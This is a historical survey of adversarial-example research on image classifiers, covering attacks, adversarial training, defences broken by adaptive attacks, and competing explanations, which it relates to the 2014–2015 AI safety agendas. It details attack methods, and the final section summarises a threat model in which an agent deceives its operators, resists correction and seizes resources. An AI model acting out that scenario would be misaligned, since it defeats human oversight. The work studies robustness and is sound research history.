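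Different models also often assign the same wrong label. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained on the same task all resemble the linear classifier trained on the same data. To test this, they made adversarial digits against a deep maxout network and tested a linear classifier and an RBF network on them. An RBF network scores an image by its closeness to stored patterns, so it should behave much less linearly. On digits that both the maxout network and the linear classifier got wrong, the two gave the same wrong label 84.6% of the time. For the maxout and RBF networks, the figure was 54.3%.

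The difference fits the hypothesis, but 54.3% is high agreement for a supposedly nonlinear model. The RBF network agreed with the linear classifier about as often, and Goodfellow and colleagues took this as a sign that the RBF network also behaves partly linearly. That interpretation makes the hypothesis harder to refute. They conceded that the hypothesis does not explain all the shared mistakes.

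They had clearer results against two other explanations:

- Some thought that a model would resist if it learned what real digits look like, instead of only how to tell them apart. A model of this kind, with an ordinary error rate of 0.88%, misclassified 97.5% of adversarial digits at ε = 0.25.
- Others thought that the errors were quirks of single networks that would average out. An ensemble of twelve maxout networks misclassified 91.1% of digits altered to fool all twelve together, and 87.9% of digits altered to fool just one of them.

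The RBF network misclassified 55.4% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those answers was only 1.2%, against 60.6% on ordinary digits. A user could have set a confidence threshold and ignored answers below it. But RBF networks do not generalise well, and when Goodfellow and colleagues tried deeper models built on similar principles, every version that resisted the attack also had a high error rate on its training set. They concluded that models that are easy to optimise are easy to perturb.

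### Training on the attack

Adversarial training means training a model on adversarial examples made against it, so that it learns to classify them correctly. Szegedy and colleagues had tried this with their slow search, which made large experiments expensive. The altered images also go out of date, because each training step changes the weights they were made to exploit. With the fast method, Goodfellow and colleagues could make new ones at every step. They trained the network on a mixed loss:

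αJ(θ, x, y) + (1 − α)J(θ, x + ε sign(∇J), y)

The first term is the loss on the ordinary image and the second is the loss on its altered copy. The constant α sets the balance. They used 0.5, their first guess, and did not try other values. One round of training goes as follows:

1. Take a batch of labelled digits and compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, using the current weights.
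2. Change every pixel by 0.25 in the direction of the gradient's sign, and keep the original label.
3. Compute the loss on the ordinary digits and on the altered ones, and average the two.
4. Adjust the weights slightly to lower this average, then go back to the first step with a new batch.

The initial aim was again better performance on ordinary digits. Adversarial training reduced the test error of a maxout network with 240 units per layer from 0.94% to 0.84%, or ten fewer errors on a test set of 10,000 digits. Goodfellow and colleagues then enlarged the layers to 1,600 units. The larger network overfitted slightly without adversarial training, with an error of 1.14%, but averaged 0.782% over five training runs with it. This was the best published result for methods that ignore how the pixels are arranged, although it was not statistically different from an earlier result of 0.79%.

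Unlike Szegedy and colleagues, they also reported the results of attacking the network again after retraining it. The error rate on adversarial digits fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, though the retrained network's average confidence in its remaining errors was still 81.4%. These figures are from the third version of the paper, dated 20 March 2015, so anyone writing an agenda that January may have seen different ones in the first version.

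Training on random noise did not work as a substitute for adversarial training. Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on digits in which each pixel moved up or down by 0.25 at random, and another on digits with random changes of any size up to 0.25. The attack still produced error rates of 86.2% on the first network and 90.4% on the second. This is expected under the linear argument, because random changes cancel out in the weighted sums, so they rarely give the network a hard example to learn from.

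### What the 17.9% leaves out

Goodfellow and colleagues measured the improvement with the same attack they had used in training. The 17.9% figure is the share of digits on which one step along the gradient's sign succeeded. Other changes of the same size might have worked on more digits, so the worst-case error could have been much higher.

Their own transfer results show that it was at least somewhat higher. Digits altered to fool the original network produced an error rate of 19.6% on the retrained one, more than digits altered using the retrained network's own weights. An attacker who knows those weights can also use the digits made with the original network. At least 19.6% of the test digits therefore had an altered version within the limit that the retrained network misclassified, and the attack using its own weights missed some of these.

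The paper claimed only that the model had become "somewhat resistant". Goodfellow, McDaniel and Papernot later wrote in *Making Machine Learning Robust Against Adversarial Inputs* that adversarial training generally works against attacks that take little computation, but that attackers can break it with longer searches or with attacks made without access to the weights. They also warned that a model that resists the fast method in a test may still be vulnerable to the L-BFGS search of 2013. The original adversarial training experiment covered only handwritten digits, so in 2015 it gave little reason to expect the same gain on photographs.

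### A cleaned image and a second attack

*Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples* (Gu and Rigazio, 2014), which dates from the same month and is cited by Goodfellow and colleagues, contains a more instructive test of a defence. Gu and Rigazio tried to clean the image before it reached the classifier. They altered MNIST digits with a version of the L-BFGS search, set so that at least 99% of the altered digits fooled the classifier.

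A strong blur cut a convolutional network's error rate on adversarial digits from 100% to 43.8%, but raised its error rate on ordinary digits from 0.9% to 4%. Gu and Rigazio got much better results with an autoencoder, a network that outputs an image, which they trained to turn adversarial digits back into the originals and leave ordinary digits alone. With the autoencoder in front, the convolutional network misclassified only 2.6% of the adversarial digits made against it. An autoencoder trained on attacks against one classifier also cleaned up attacks against the others, cutting the error rate from about 100% to below 10% in every combination.

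Had Gu and Rigazio stopped there, they could have reported a nearly complete defence. Instead they treated the autoencoder and the classifier as a single, longer network. An attacker can compute the gradient through both parts and run the search again on the combination. This is an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with knowledge of the particular defence it must defeat. The new search succeeded with smaller changes than before:

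| Classifier | Average distortion, classifier alone | With autoencoder in front | With penalty in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100-100 network | 0.084 | 0.049 | 0.107 |
| 200-200 network | 0.087 | 0.051 | 0.102 |
| Classifier built on an autoencoder layer | 0.098 | 0.043 | 0.106 |
| Convolutional network | 0.095 | 0.038 | 0.106 |

The formula that Gu and Rigazio print for distortion lacks the square root that Szegedy and colleagues used, so it is safest to compare these figures only with each other. The defence more than halved the distortion needed to fool the convolutional network. Gu and Rigazio tentatively suggested that the autoencoder had learned to restore pictures without using any information about the classification task, and so added weaknesses of its own. An autoencoder trained only to remove random noise had the same flaw.

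The last column shows their alternative, the Deep Contractive Network. Its training penalizes large changes in each layer's output when the layer's input changes slightly. The penalty resembles one that Szegedy and colleagues had proposed but not tried, except that it applies around the training images instead of bounding the change over all possible inputs. The attack still succeeded every time but needed 8% to 27% more distortion. On ordinary digits, the error rate stayed the same for one classifier and rose by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points for the other three. Adding random noise to every layer of the 200-200 network during training worked nearly as well as the penalty, with the attack needing a distortion of 0.099 instead of 0.102.

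Of the work published by the end of 2014, this experiment bears most directly on AI safety. A system passed a demanding test for the exact failure its designers had in mind, but an attacker who took the fix into account could break it more easily than the original system. Readers could see this at the time, without knowing the later history of broken defences. But the paper came out only weeks before *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence*, and it concerned small networks that read digits.

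### The min-max objective

Goodfellow and colleagues had remarked that one can see adversarial training as minimising the worst-case error against an adversary. In November 2015, two groups made this idea the basis of their training methods. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2015), in *Learning with a Strong Adversary*, and Shaham, Yamada and Negahban (2015), in *Understanding Adversarial Training*, arrived at essentially the same objective:

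min_θ Σᵢ max_{‖ηᵢ‖ ≤ ε} J(θ, xᵢ + ηᵢ, yᵢ)

It is easiest to read from the inside out:

- J(θ, xᵢ + ηᵢ, yᵢ) is the loss on training image number i after the change ηᵢ. The correct label yᵢ stays the same.
- The maximum is the attacker's move. For each image separately, the attacker picks the change that makes the loss as large as possible. The norm and the limit ε determine which changes are allowed.
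- The sum adds up these worst losses over all the training images.
- The minimum is the trainer's move. The trainer looks for the weights θ that make the sum as small as possible, knowing that the attacker will respond to whatever weights the trainer picks.

Suppose network A has a loss of 0.1 on an image and a loss of 3 after the worst permitted change, while network B has losses of 0.2 and 0.5. B is better under the min-max objective, although A is better under the ordinary one. Huang and colleagues note that if J is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, the min-max objective becomes the misclassification error under perturbation. This is the worst-case error defined earlier, measured on the training images. In practice, training uses a smooth loss instead, as in the 2013 search.

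Logistic regression is a case where the attacker's best move is known exactly. With labels y of +1 and −1 and a constant b added to the weighted sum, the worst change of size ε reduces the margin y(w·x + b) by ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|), as in the linear argument. The trainer therefore minimises the average of

log(1 + exp(ε(|w₁| + … + |wₙ|) − y(w·x + b)))

Goodfellow and colleagues had derived this in 2014, although their printed formula has a sign error for the label −1. It resembles weight decay because large weights raise the loss. Unlike ordinary weight decay, though, the penalty is inside the loss and fades when the model classifies an image with a comfortable margin. When they applied ordinary weight decay to the first layer of a maxout network, even a coefficient of 0.0025, a hundredth of the ε they used in adversarial training, left the network with a training error above 5%.

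Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, and the attacker's best response changes when the trainer changes the weights. Goodfellow and colleagues had listed as a shortcoming that their method could not predict this change, because the sign function has no useful derivative. Huang and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, the trainer can ignore it. If η* is the attacker's best change for the current weights, the gradient of the worst-case loss equals the ordinary gradient at x + η*, with η* held fixed. The trainer can therefore find the worst image, treat it as an ordinary training image and update the weights. The proof requires the true worst image, but a fast attack supplies only an approximation.

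Both groups approximated it with a single step. Shaham and colleagues use a linear approximation of the loss. They take one step that changes each image to raise the loss, then one step that adjusts the weights to lower it. They estimate that this doubles the training time. The best single step for changing an image depends on the norm. Under the max norm it is the fast gradient sign method, and under the L2 norm it follows the gradient. Under the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes, it alters only the pixel with the largest gradient. Changing that one pixel was enough to fool a network on some MNIST digits. Because the 2014 training used the fast gradient sign method, it is close to a special case of the 2015 methods, except that Goodfellow and colleagues also trained on ordinary images and the 2015 methods train only on altered ones.

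Shaham and colleagues first made 1,203 altered digits and 1,712 altered photographs that fooled an ordinarily trained network every time. They then retrained the network with each norm and measured its accuracy:

| Training | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, altered | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.09% | 0% | 90.79% | 0% |
| Min-max, L1 norm | 99.16% | 33.83% | 91.11% | 56.31% |
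| Min-max, L2 norm | 99.28% | 76.55% | 91.04% | 59.92% |
| Min-max, max norm | 99.33% | 79.96% | 91.36% | 65.01% |

Accuracy on ordinary images rose slightly in every case. But the altered images were made against the old network, so an attacker who had seen the new one would do better. Shaham and colleagues therefore attacked each retrained network afresh and found it harder to fool than the original, though they used only the fast gradient sign method. Their literature review also cites Corey Kereliuk and colleagues, who had trained music classifiers on adversarial examples that year and found that this did not make them more resistant.

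Huang and colleagues looked for a stronger attack. For each wrong label, they used the gradients of the network's outputs to estimate the smallest change to the input that would make that label score as high as the correct one, and then used the smallest of these changes. On MNIST, this lowered accuracy more than the fast gradient sign method did. However, they compared the attacks at equal L2 norm, which puts the fast gradient sign method at a disadvantage because it is designed for the max norm. The new attack was only slightly better than a plain step along the gradient and multiplied the computation by the number of labels, so they used the plain step for training.

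The objective is defined by the worst permitted change to each image, but a single step finds a harmful change that may not be the worst. The loss that training lowers is therefore at most the worst-case loss, and may be far below it. Shaham and colleagues mention L-BFGS and projected gradient descent as more thorough ways to search. Projected gradient descent takes repeated steps and moves the image back inside the limit whenever a step takes it outside. They judged a full search at every update impractical.

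## 2014 to 2016: the dispute over what the errors showed about learned representations

By the end of 2014, researchers agreed that slightly altered images fooled accurate networks, but they disagreed about why. One possibility was that networks reached high test scores without learning what a dog or a 7 is. Another was that most classifiers share the weakness, in which case it was not an argument against deep learning in particular.

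### Three explanations and their predictions

Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that adversarial examples lie in extremely rare pockets scattered throughout the space of images. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed models that are too linear, which lets many tiny changes to the input add up to a large change in the score. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016), Tanay and Griffin blamed decision boundaries that run too close to the data. The table shows what each explanation predicts. Some entries are inferences from how the explanation works, since its proponents did not state every prediction.

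| Explanation | Transfer between models | Simple linear models | More training data | Another architecture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare pockets | No reason to expect it | Immune, because their boundary is flat | Helps only if it reaches the pockets | A less nonlinear one should help |
| Excessive linearity | Expected, because models learn similar weights | Vulnerable | Little help, because the weights stay similar | A more nonlinear one should help |
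| Tilted boundary | No clear prediction | Vulnerable only if the boundary tilts | Should help by reducing overfitting | Matters less than good regularisation |

Tanay and Griffin illustrate Szegedy and colleagues' comparison with the rational numbers by describing a classifier that sorts numbers into positive and negative but gets every rational number wrong. Testing it on random numbers would almost certainly find no errors, yet every number has errors arbitrarily close to it. The comparison does not explain why training would produce such a strange rule, and Szegedy and colleagues had offered only the high nonlinearity of deep networks as an explanation.

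Evidence counted against the pocket explanation from the start. Szegedy and colleagues had themselves fooled linear classifiers, whose flat decision boundaries cannot form pockets. They had also found that adversarial examples made for one model often fooled others, and Goodfellow and colleagues asked why several highly nonlinear models should give the same wrong label to the same unfamiliar input.

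The linear explanation fits both findings. It also implies that one perturbation should work on many images, because the perturbation's direction matters more than the image it is added to. Goodfellow and colleagues drew that conclusion in 2014, and *Universal adversarial perturbations* supported it in October 2016. A single, barely visible pattern made leading networks mislabel most natural images, including images not used to compute it. The pattern also worked well on other networks.

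### The case against linearity

Tanay and Griffin, of University College London, accepted that linear classifiers could fail but denied that linearity was the cause. They pointed out that the change in a weighted sum grows with the number of pixels, but so does the sum itself, so the ratio between the two can stay the same.

They tested this by enlarging MNIST's 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and training a linear support vector machine on each size. Fooling the classifier on 99% of test digits took a perturbation with an L2 norm of 4.6 for the small digits and 31 for the large ones. Both amount to a typical change of about 0.16 per pixel, although the large digits have 51 times as many pixels. But enlarging a digit adds hardly any detail, so the test shows only that extra pixels do not by themselves make a classifier easier to fool.

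They also built a problem on which a linear classifier has no adversarial examples. Each image was 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise on the left half. The right half was black in one class and white in the other. After training on 5,000 images of each class, the classifier ignored the left half and weighted all the pixels on the right about equally. An attacker who follows the gradient from an image in the black class turns its right half grey and then white. By the time the classifier assigns the other label with confidence, a person would assign that label too.

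Their last objection was that the linear failures on MNIST looked different from those of deep networks. The perturbation that turns a 3 into a 7 for a linear classifier is easy to see and resembles the difference between an average 3 and an average 7, while the perturbation for GoogLeNet is invisible and looks like noise. Goodfellow and colleagues had looked at a very similar linear pattern and judged that people would not readily connect it with 3s and 7s, so the disagreement was partly about how to interpret such images.

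### How a boundary can tilt

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that natural images occupy only a thin part of the space of possible images. Suppose that images vary in one direction, with class A at −1 and class B at +1, but not in a second direction. A boundary midway between the classes, at right angles to the first direction, is 1 unit from every image. If the boundary tilts by 89 degrees, it runs almost parallel to the data and still labels every ordinary image correctly, but each image is now only 0.017 units away. An attacker can cross it with a tiny step in the second direction, along which test images do not vary. Random noise rarely crosses it, because in a space with thousands of dimensions hardly any of the noise points that way.

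Real data vary at least a little in most directions, so tilting has some cost. For data with a bell-shaped spread, tilting the boundary from angle θ₁ to angle θ₂ changes this share of the labels:

(1/π) × [arctan(r tan θ₂) − arctan(r tan θ₁)]

Here r is the spread of the data in the tilting direction divided by its spread in the other direction. If r is 0.001, tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes only 0.2% of the labels, but brings the boundary about six times closer to an image that lies along the main direction. The tilt would make the attacker's job much easier while barely changing the result of an ordinary test.

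Tanay and Griffin tested whether training produces such tilts by training linear classifiers on 3s and 7s with seven strengths of regularisation, the penalty that discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely. They measured the angle between each classifier's weights and the line joining the average 3 to the average 7. The angle was about 4 degrees with the strongest regularisation and reached about 83 degrees with little regularisation. Test error was lowest at intermediate strengths. The weakly regularised classifiers had overfitted, and the perturbations that fooled them were faint and noisy, like those that fooled GoogLeNet. Tanay and Griffin therefore hypothesised that adversarial examples for deep networks also come from overfitting.

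Their final experiment makes that harder to accept. They rescaled the pixels in two standard ways before training, and each slightly improved performance on test digits. But the angle was about 86 degrees after the first and 90 degrees after the second, when a change on the order of 10⁻¹⁸ was enough to alter the label. A classifier can evidently do well on new digits and still have a badly tilted boundary, which is not overfitting as people usually understand it. Tanay and Griffin extended the idea to deep networks only as a hypothesis and did not discuss transfer. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) later gave the tilting account some support. It proposes that adversarial training works by removing the tilt in directions where the data vary little.

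Their paper came out in August 2016, after all four central safety agendas. It describes the linear explanation as generally accepted at the time, so nobody can fault the agendas for relying on it.

### Fooling images

All three explanations were about images nearly identical to ordinary ones. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) instead studied images that resemble nothing but that a network labels with high confidence. They attacked LeNet, a digit classifier with an error rate of 0.94%, and a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet's 1,000 categories.

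They bred the images with an evolutionary algorithm that kept the best image found so far for every label. At each step, the program picked one of these images at random, altered it and ran the network on the result. If the new image scored higher than the current best for any label, it took that place. Nguyen and colleagues represented the images in two ways:

- In the direct encoding, every pixel had its own numbers, which started as random noise. Each number had a 10% chance of changing at first, and this rate halved every 1,000 generations.
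- In the indirect encoding, a small network of mathematical functions computed each pixel's colour from its position. A sine function produces repeated stripes and a Gaussian function produces symmetry, so these images contained regular patterns.

The second encoding could produce recognisable pictures. Visitors to the website Picbreeder had bred some by selecting the images they liked, and AlexNet often gave these pictures labels related to the names people had given them. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped their own experiment would also produce recognisable pictures.

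| Network | Encoding | Generations | Median confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | direct | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet | indirect | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet | direct | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet | indirect | 5,000 | 88.11% |

For comparison, AlexNet's median confidence was 86.7% on natural photographs that it labelled correctly. Even the directly encoded images, which looked like television static, received at least 99% confidence for 45 of the 1,000 labels. A third method, which followed the gradient instead of evolving the images, also reached 99.99%.

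The patterned images often contained features of the labeled object. The "starfish" had the orange of a starfish and the blue of water, and the "baseball" had red stitching on white. Many images repeated one element, and in many of these, removing some copies slightly lowered the network's confidence. Nguyen and colleagues concluded that networks tend to learn small and middle-sized features rather than the overall structure of objects. This is fairly good evidence that AlexNet's "baseball" category differed from a person's concept of a baseball, though it also shows that the network had learned something true about baseballs.

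Many of the images also fooled other networks. Two copies of AlexNet that differed only in their random starting weights gave the same label to 64.4% of the images evolved for one of them. Agreement fell to about 20% between AlexNet and GoogLeNet. Only 6.1% of images received at least 99% confidence from both copies of AlexNet.

### Retraining on the fooling images

Training a network to give fooling images their own label did not protect it against new ones on MNIST. Nguyen and colleagues added 6,000 fooling images to the training set and retrained LeNet. They then repeatedly evolved new images against the latest network, added 1,000 of them to the training set and retrained, until they had a fifteenth network. By then about a quarter of the training images were fooling images, but new ones still fooled the network with a median confidence of 99.15%.

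On ImageNet, a single round of retraining with 9,000 fooling images cut the network's median confidence in newly bred images from 88.1% to 11.7%, without raising its error rate on ordinary photographs. The retrained network also assigned 45 of 70 Picbreeder images to the new category, although it had never seen images like them, apparently because it had learned to recognise the style of the encoding. Nguyen and colleagues used only the indirect encoding in these retraining tests, so the result does not show how the network would fare against static or gradient-made images.

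They suspected the cause was how classifiers divide up the space of possible images. A classifier only has to separate the training categories, so it may assign a label to an enormous region that contains few real examples. It will then label an image deep inside that region with high confidence, however strange the image looks. A model that also learned how probable each image is could discount the strange ones, but nobody could yet train such a model well on ImageNet.

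Goodfellow and colleagues replied in an appendix that the search had been needlessly elaborate. A linear score keeps growing as an input moves away from the data, so random noise should be enough to produce confident errors. They gave random noise to several digit classifiers and counted any label with more than 50% confidence as an error. A maxout network failed on 98.35% of the noise images and a linear classifier on 59.8%, but an RBF network never failed. On CIFAR-10, one gradient step from random noise produced a chosen label 75.3% of the time.

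This is strong evidence that fooling images are not unique to deep networks. It is weaker evidence about large photograph classifiers, because noise can more easily push one label's probability above 50% when there are ten labels than when there are a thousand, and because Nguyen and colleagues' direct encoding had worked poorly on ImageNet. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledged that ImageNet might be an exception. They also trained a network that made no errors on random noise, but noise altered by a single gradient step still fooled it.

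In a December 2014 paper, Nguyen and colleagues mentioned practical dangers, including for face recognition at security cameras and for driverless cars. Safety researchers could therefore cite an existing connection to real systems.

### Matching one image's representation to another's

So far attackers had aimed at the label, which comes out of the last layer. Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2015), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, first released in November 2015, aimed at the layers in between. They started with a source image x and a target image x_t from a different class, and picked one layer of the network. Writing h(x) for that layer's activations, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) gives their problem as:

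minimise ‖h(x′) − h(x_t)‖₂² subject to ‖x′ − x‖∞ < ε

Sabour and colleagues adapted the L-BFGS search of 2013 to alter a source image so that its activations come as close as possible to those of a target image. Every pixel of the altered image x′ must stay within ε of the source, so x′ still looks like the source.

The researchers needed only imperceptible changes to the source images. They then reconstructed pictures from a layer's activations for the altered images, and these reconstructions resembled the target images. If the source showed a dog and the target a bus, a person would see a dog in the altered image but something like a bus in the reconstruction.

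This attack changes more than the label. The later layers receive only these activations, so if the match is close enough, they will process the dog image as they would a bus image whatever their task is, and the attacker does not need to know the task. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned that researchers were wrong to use the distance between network features to measure how similar two images look. Sabour and colleagues' experiment directly demonstrated this problem, and it was public seven months before *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

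Adversarial attacks that change the label a network gives an image also disturb its inner layers. According to *Towards Interpretable Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Adversarial Examples* (2017), most adversarial images had representations much closer to those of real images of the wrong class, and many had moved away from those of real images of their original class. So when an attack makes a network mislabel a dog, the fault is in the network's internal representation as well as the final label.

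But learning may not be the cause of this. *Visualizing Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Using Natural Pre-Images* (2015) cites work by Tatu and colleagues showing that noise can give any two images nearly identical descriptions under SIFT, a method engineers designed by hand to describe image patches. This seems odd, because one can largely reconstruct a natural image from its SIFT description. The necessary noise probably hardly ever occurs in natural images, so a description can work well on them and still fail when an attacker adds that noise.

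### The argument about concepts

The first of the public arguments began in a reading group on 13 November 2014, when Cosma Shalizi, a lecturer at Carnegie Mellon, presented the 2013 paper. In his slides, *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers*, he inferred that the features people use to perceive images must be very different from a network's. He did not think the networks had malfunctioned, because they had learned to generalise from a finite set of images with large gaps between them, and nothing in that task rewards smooth behaviour inside the gaps. He asked whether ten million images were too few, and how many a baby sees in its first year.

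David Choi, an audience member, suggested that the errors might be a general effect of high dimensions. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional body lies close to its surface, so most points may be close to some decision boundary. When Nguyen and colleagues' paper came out a month later, Shalizi added a note combining the two results. A network's label could change completely after alterations too small for a person to see, and could stay the same after alterations that destroyed the picture for a person. He thought it entirely possible that any method with many features was open to similar attacks, and he wondered about trying one on the neurons in macaques that respond to faces. He did not post these notes until August 2019, too late for the early safety agendas to use them.

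Zachary Lipton, then a doctoral student in San Diego, defended deep learning on the website KDnuggets. In *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws*, he wrote that deep learning's success had tempted many people to look for its shortcomings, but that many of the problems they found are common to most machine learning. The post was online by October 2015, when KDnuggets listed it beside his *Does Deep Learning Come from the Devil?* (2015).

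After Ian Goodfellow commented on Lipton's post, the site's editor asked him to write a separate piece. *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples* corrects eight misconceptions and draws on his December 2014 experiments. He reported that he and his colleagues had fooled every kind of model they had tested, including nearest neighbour, which copies the label of the most similar training image. The most resistant technique they knew of was a deep network with adversarial training. He also rejected the idea that adversarial examples are hard to find, and mentioned a network that had labelled about 70% of random noise images as horses.

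Deep networks had a theoretical advantage over linear models in resisting adversarial examples. A linear model cannot keep its output constant around each training image and still give different outputs to different classes. A network with a large enough hidden layer can in principle do both, although ordinary training does not require it to. On this view, critics who singled out deep learning were faulting the one family of models that might avoid the problem.

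Goodfellow also argued that human brains do not make the same mistakes. If they did, images made to fool networks would transfer to people and appear as optical illusions. The argument is suggestive but depends on these images transferring reliably. Szegedy and colleagues' smallest perturbations often failed to transfer even between small networks trained to recognize digits, so people could have similar weaknesses without experiencing such illusions.

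Lipton and Goodfellow were right that the weakness was not special to deep learning. That does not rebut the charge that networks lack the concepts their accuracy suggests, because other classifiers may lack them too. Goodfellow himself agreed with the charge. In the 2014 paper, he and his colleagues wrote that modern classifiers had not learned the concepts that determine the right label, and had instead built a "Potemkin village" that works well on natural data but is exposed as a fake elsewhere. A shared flaw is worse for safety than one limited to deep networks, because developers could not avoid it by choosing another standard method. In his KDnuggets post, however, the reasons Goodfellow gives for caring are better accuracy and protection against adversaries such as spammers, and he does not mention advanced AI.

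### Later explanations

Researchers continued to propose causes. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* describes one hypothesis in which training images stop influencing the decision boundary once the network classifies them correctly, which can leave the boundary close to those images. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues proposed that networks rely on patterns that predict the label but that people cannot perceive. Changing such a pattern would change the network's label without visibly changing the image. Networks trained for the same task would tend to find the same patterns, which would explain transfer. On this account, the networks learned real properties of the images, but not the concepts people mean by the labels.

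Engstrom, Ilyas, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) found in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* that one can approximately recover an image from its representation in a network trained to resist attacks, but not in an ordinary network. In Sabour and colleagues' experiment, two images that looked quite different had almost the same representation. If the 2019 finding holds, that should not happen in networks trained to resist attacks. This suggests that the mismatch between how images look and how a network represents them depends at least partly on how developers train the network.

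More recently, researchers have looked for the cause in how networks store features. A layer with a few hundred units may have to represent thousands of features, so their directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. Suppose fifty features each overlap with "ostrich" by 0.1, so that activating any one of them by 1 also activates "ostrich" by 0.1. An attacker who activates each of the fifty by 0.2 adds 1 to "ostrich" without putting anything like an ostrich in the picture. The small effects add up as in the linear argument of 2014, but across features instead of pixels.

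Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that superposition may be a major cause of adversarial examples, or even the primary one. In toy models, they found that changing the amount of superposition changed robustness, and that adversarial training changed the amount of superposition. In ResNet18, an image network of realistic size, they tested only the effect of adversarial training on superposition. The result shows a link in a real network, but not that superposition makes the network vulnerable. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) also traces attacks to overlap between features, and leaves open whether networks suppress the resulting interference or use it. Gorton and Lewis say that researchers still don't agree on the basic mechanism behind adversarial examples.

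## The safety agendas of 2014 and 2015

By the end of 2014, the first experiments on adversarial images had been public for a year and researchers were arguing about their cause. Three safety agendas date from around this time, one from MIRI and two from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that supports research on making AI robust and beneficial. Only one cites any of the image experiments, in a single item on a long list of questions. The other two contain similar worries, but these came mostly from thinking about what a highly capable agent would do.

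### The danger the agendas had in common

All three draw on *Superintelligence* (2014), a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom. MIRI's agenda, *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014), uses Bostrom's definition of a superintelligent system as one smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. It also relies on the book for much of its account of why such a system would be dangerous.

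The argument starts from the claim that an artificial agent would by default have no human motives, such as lust for power or compassion. But almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so the agent would have a reason to take resources that people are using. People would try to stop it, so it would also have a reason to deceive its operators and resist being changed. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a system told to cure cancer. It steals resources, fills the biosphere with robotic laboratories and kidnaps test subjects, because its designers did not manage to include the condition "without doing anything bad" in its goal.

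This agent sees and reasons well, and the harm comes from its goals. A network that labels a panda "gibbon" instead gets a simple fact wrong. Someone who expects the worst harm to come from very competent systems could easily see such errors as flaws in an immature technology that progress would fix.

Bostrom's book is a long argument about risk and strategy rather than a list of technical problems, so the five-step scale does not suit it. Its influence on the agendas is easier to trace. The FLI documents cite it for the prediction that sophisticated agents will try to manipulate their own reward signals, the idea of designing an AI and its container together, and the idea of deliberately limiting the scope of an AI's goals.

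### MIRI's agenda

MIRI released its agenda on 23 December 2014, according to its *Our new technical research agenda overview* (2014). Goodfellow and colleagues' paper and the first fooling images had only just appeared. The version of the agenda in circulation is probably slightly later, because it cites MIRI reports dated 2015.

Soares and Fallenstein set three challenges: building an agent that reliably pursues the goals it is given, specifying beneficial goals, and making sure that the agent cooperates when its programmers correct their mistakes. Most of the agenda concerns the first. They ask how an agent should model a world that contains the agent itself, what makes a decision good, how an agent should reason about logical facts it has not had time to work out, and how it can trust a successor smarter than itself. None of these questions is about perception, and the agenda cites no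 papers on adversarial examples.

Three passages nevertheless come close to the subject. In one, Soares and Fallenstein argue that good behaviour in test settings is not enough to show that a system will work as intended in use. As evidence, they cite an experiment that Bird and Layzell reported in 2002, in which a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by trial and selection, had to produce an oscillator. The algorithm used the tracks on a circuit board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. It would never have found that solution in a simulation that included only the features of the board that seemed relevant.

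The evolved radio, by then a twelve-year-old example, supports their point, but the image experiments would have supported a stronger one. The radio exploited something its designers had left out of their model of the problem. Szegedy and colleagues' networks failed on inputs of the usual kind, which differed only slightly from images they had classified correctly, and a larger ordinary test would probably not have revealed the failures. These failures were more direct evidence than the radio that testing is insufficient.

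The second passage is about learning what people value. Soares and Fallenstein consider it implausible that anyone could write out human intentions as explicit rules. They use image recognition as a case where learning works. Nobody can realistically program a rule that picks out cats, but a system can learn to pick them out from examples, so perhaps a system could learn values in the same way. By then there was good evidence that a learned rule for "cat" could match people's judgements on test images but depart from them near almost any of those images, and such departures would matter if the rule were for "good".

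The agendas describe a different problem with learning values from examples. Suppose that the training data label happy people as good and needlessly suffering people as bad. The simplest rule that fits may be that human-shaped things with happy expressions are good, and a system with that rule might build large numbers of smiling mechanical figures. The training data do not show whether such figures count as good, because every happy face in them belongs to a real person.

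### Noticing what the training data leave open

In the third passage, which is the closest of all, Soares and Fallenstein propose a remedy they call "ambiguity identification". They ask how a system could find the dimensions that its training data neglect. The system would then produce new cases that resemble the old ones but differ along a neglected dimension, and ask its operators about them. In the example, it would ask whether the mechanical figures count.

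Soares and Fallenstein's proposal resembles adversarial training more than its wording suggests. An attacker's search also starts from a training example and moves it in a direction that the data have not covered. An operator shown an altered 3 would nearly always say that it is still a 3. Szegedy and colleagues in effect assumed that answer when they mixed altered digits into the training set. Their pool of adversarial examples, which they kept replacing as the network changed, was a crude version of the loop that Soares and Fallenstein wanted, with the operator's replies filled in beforehand.

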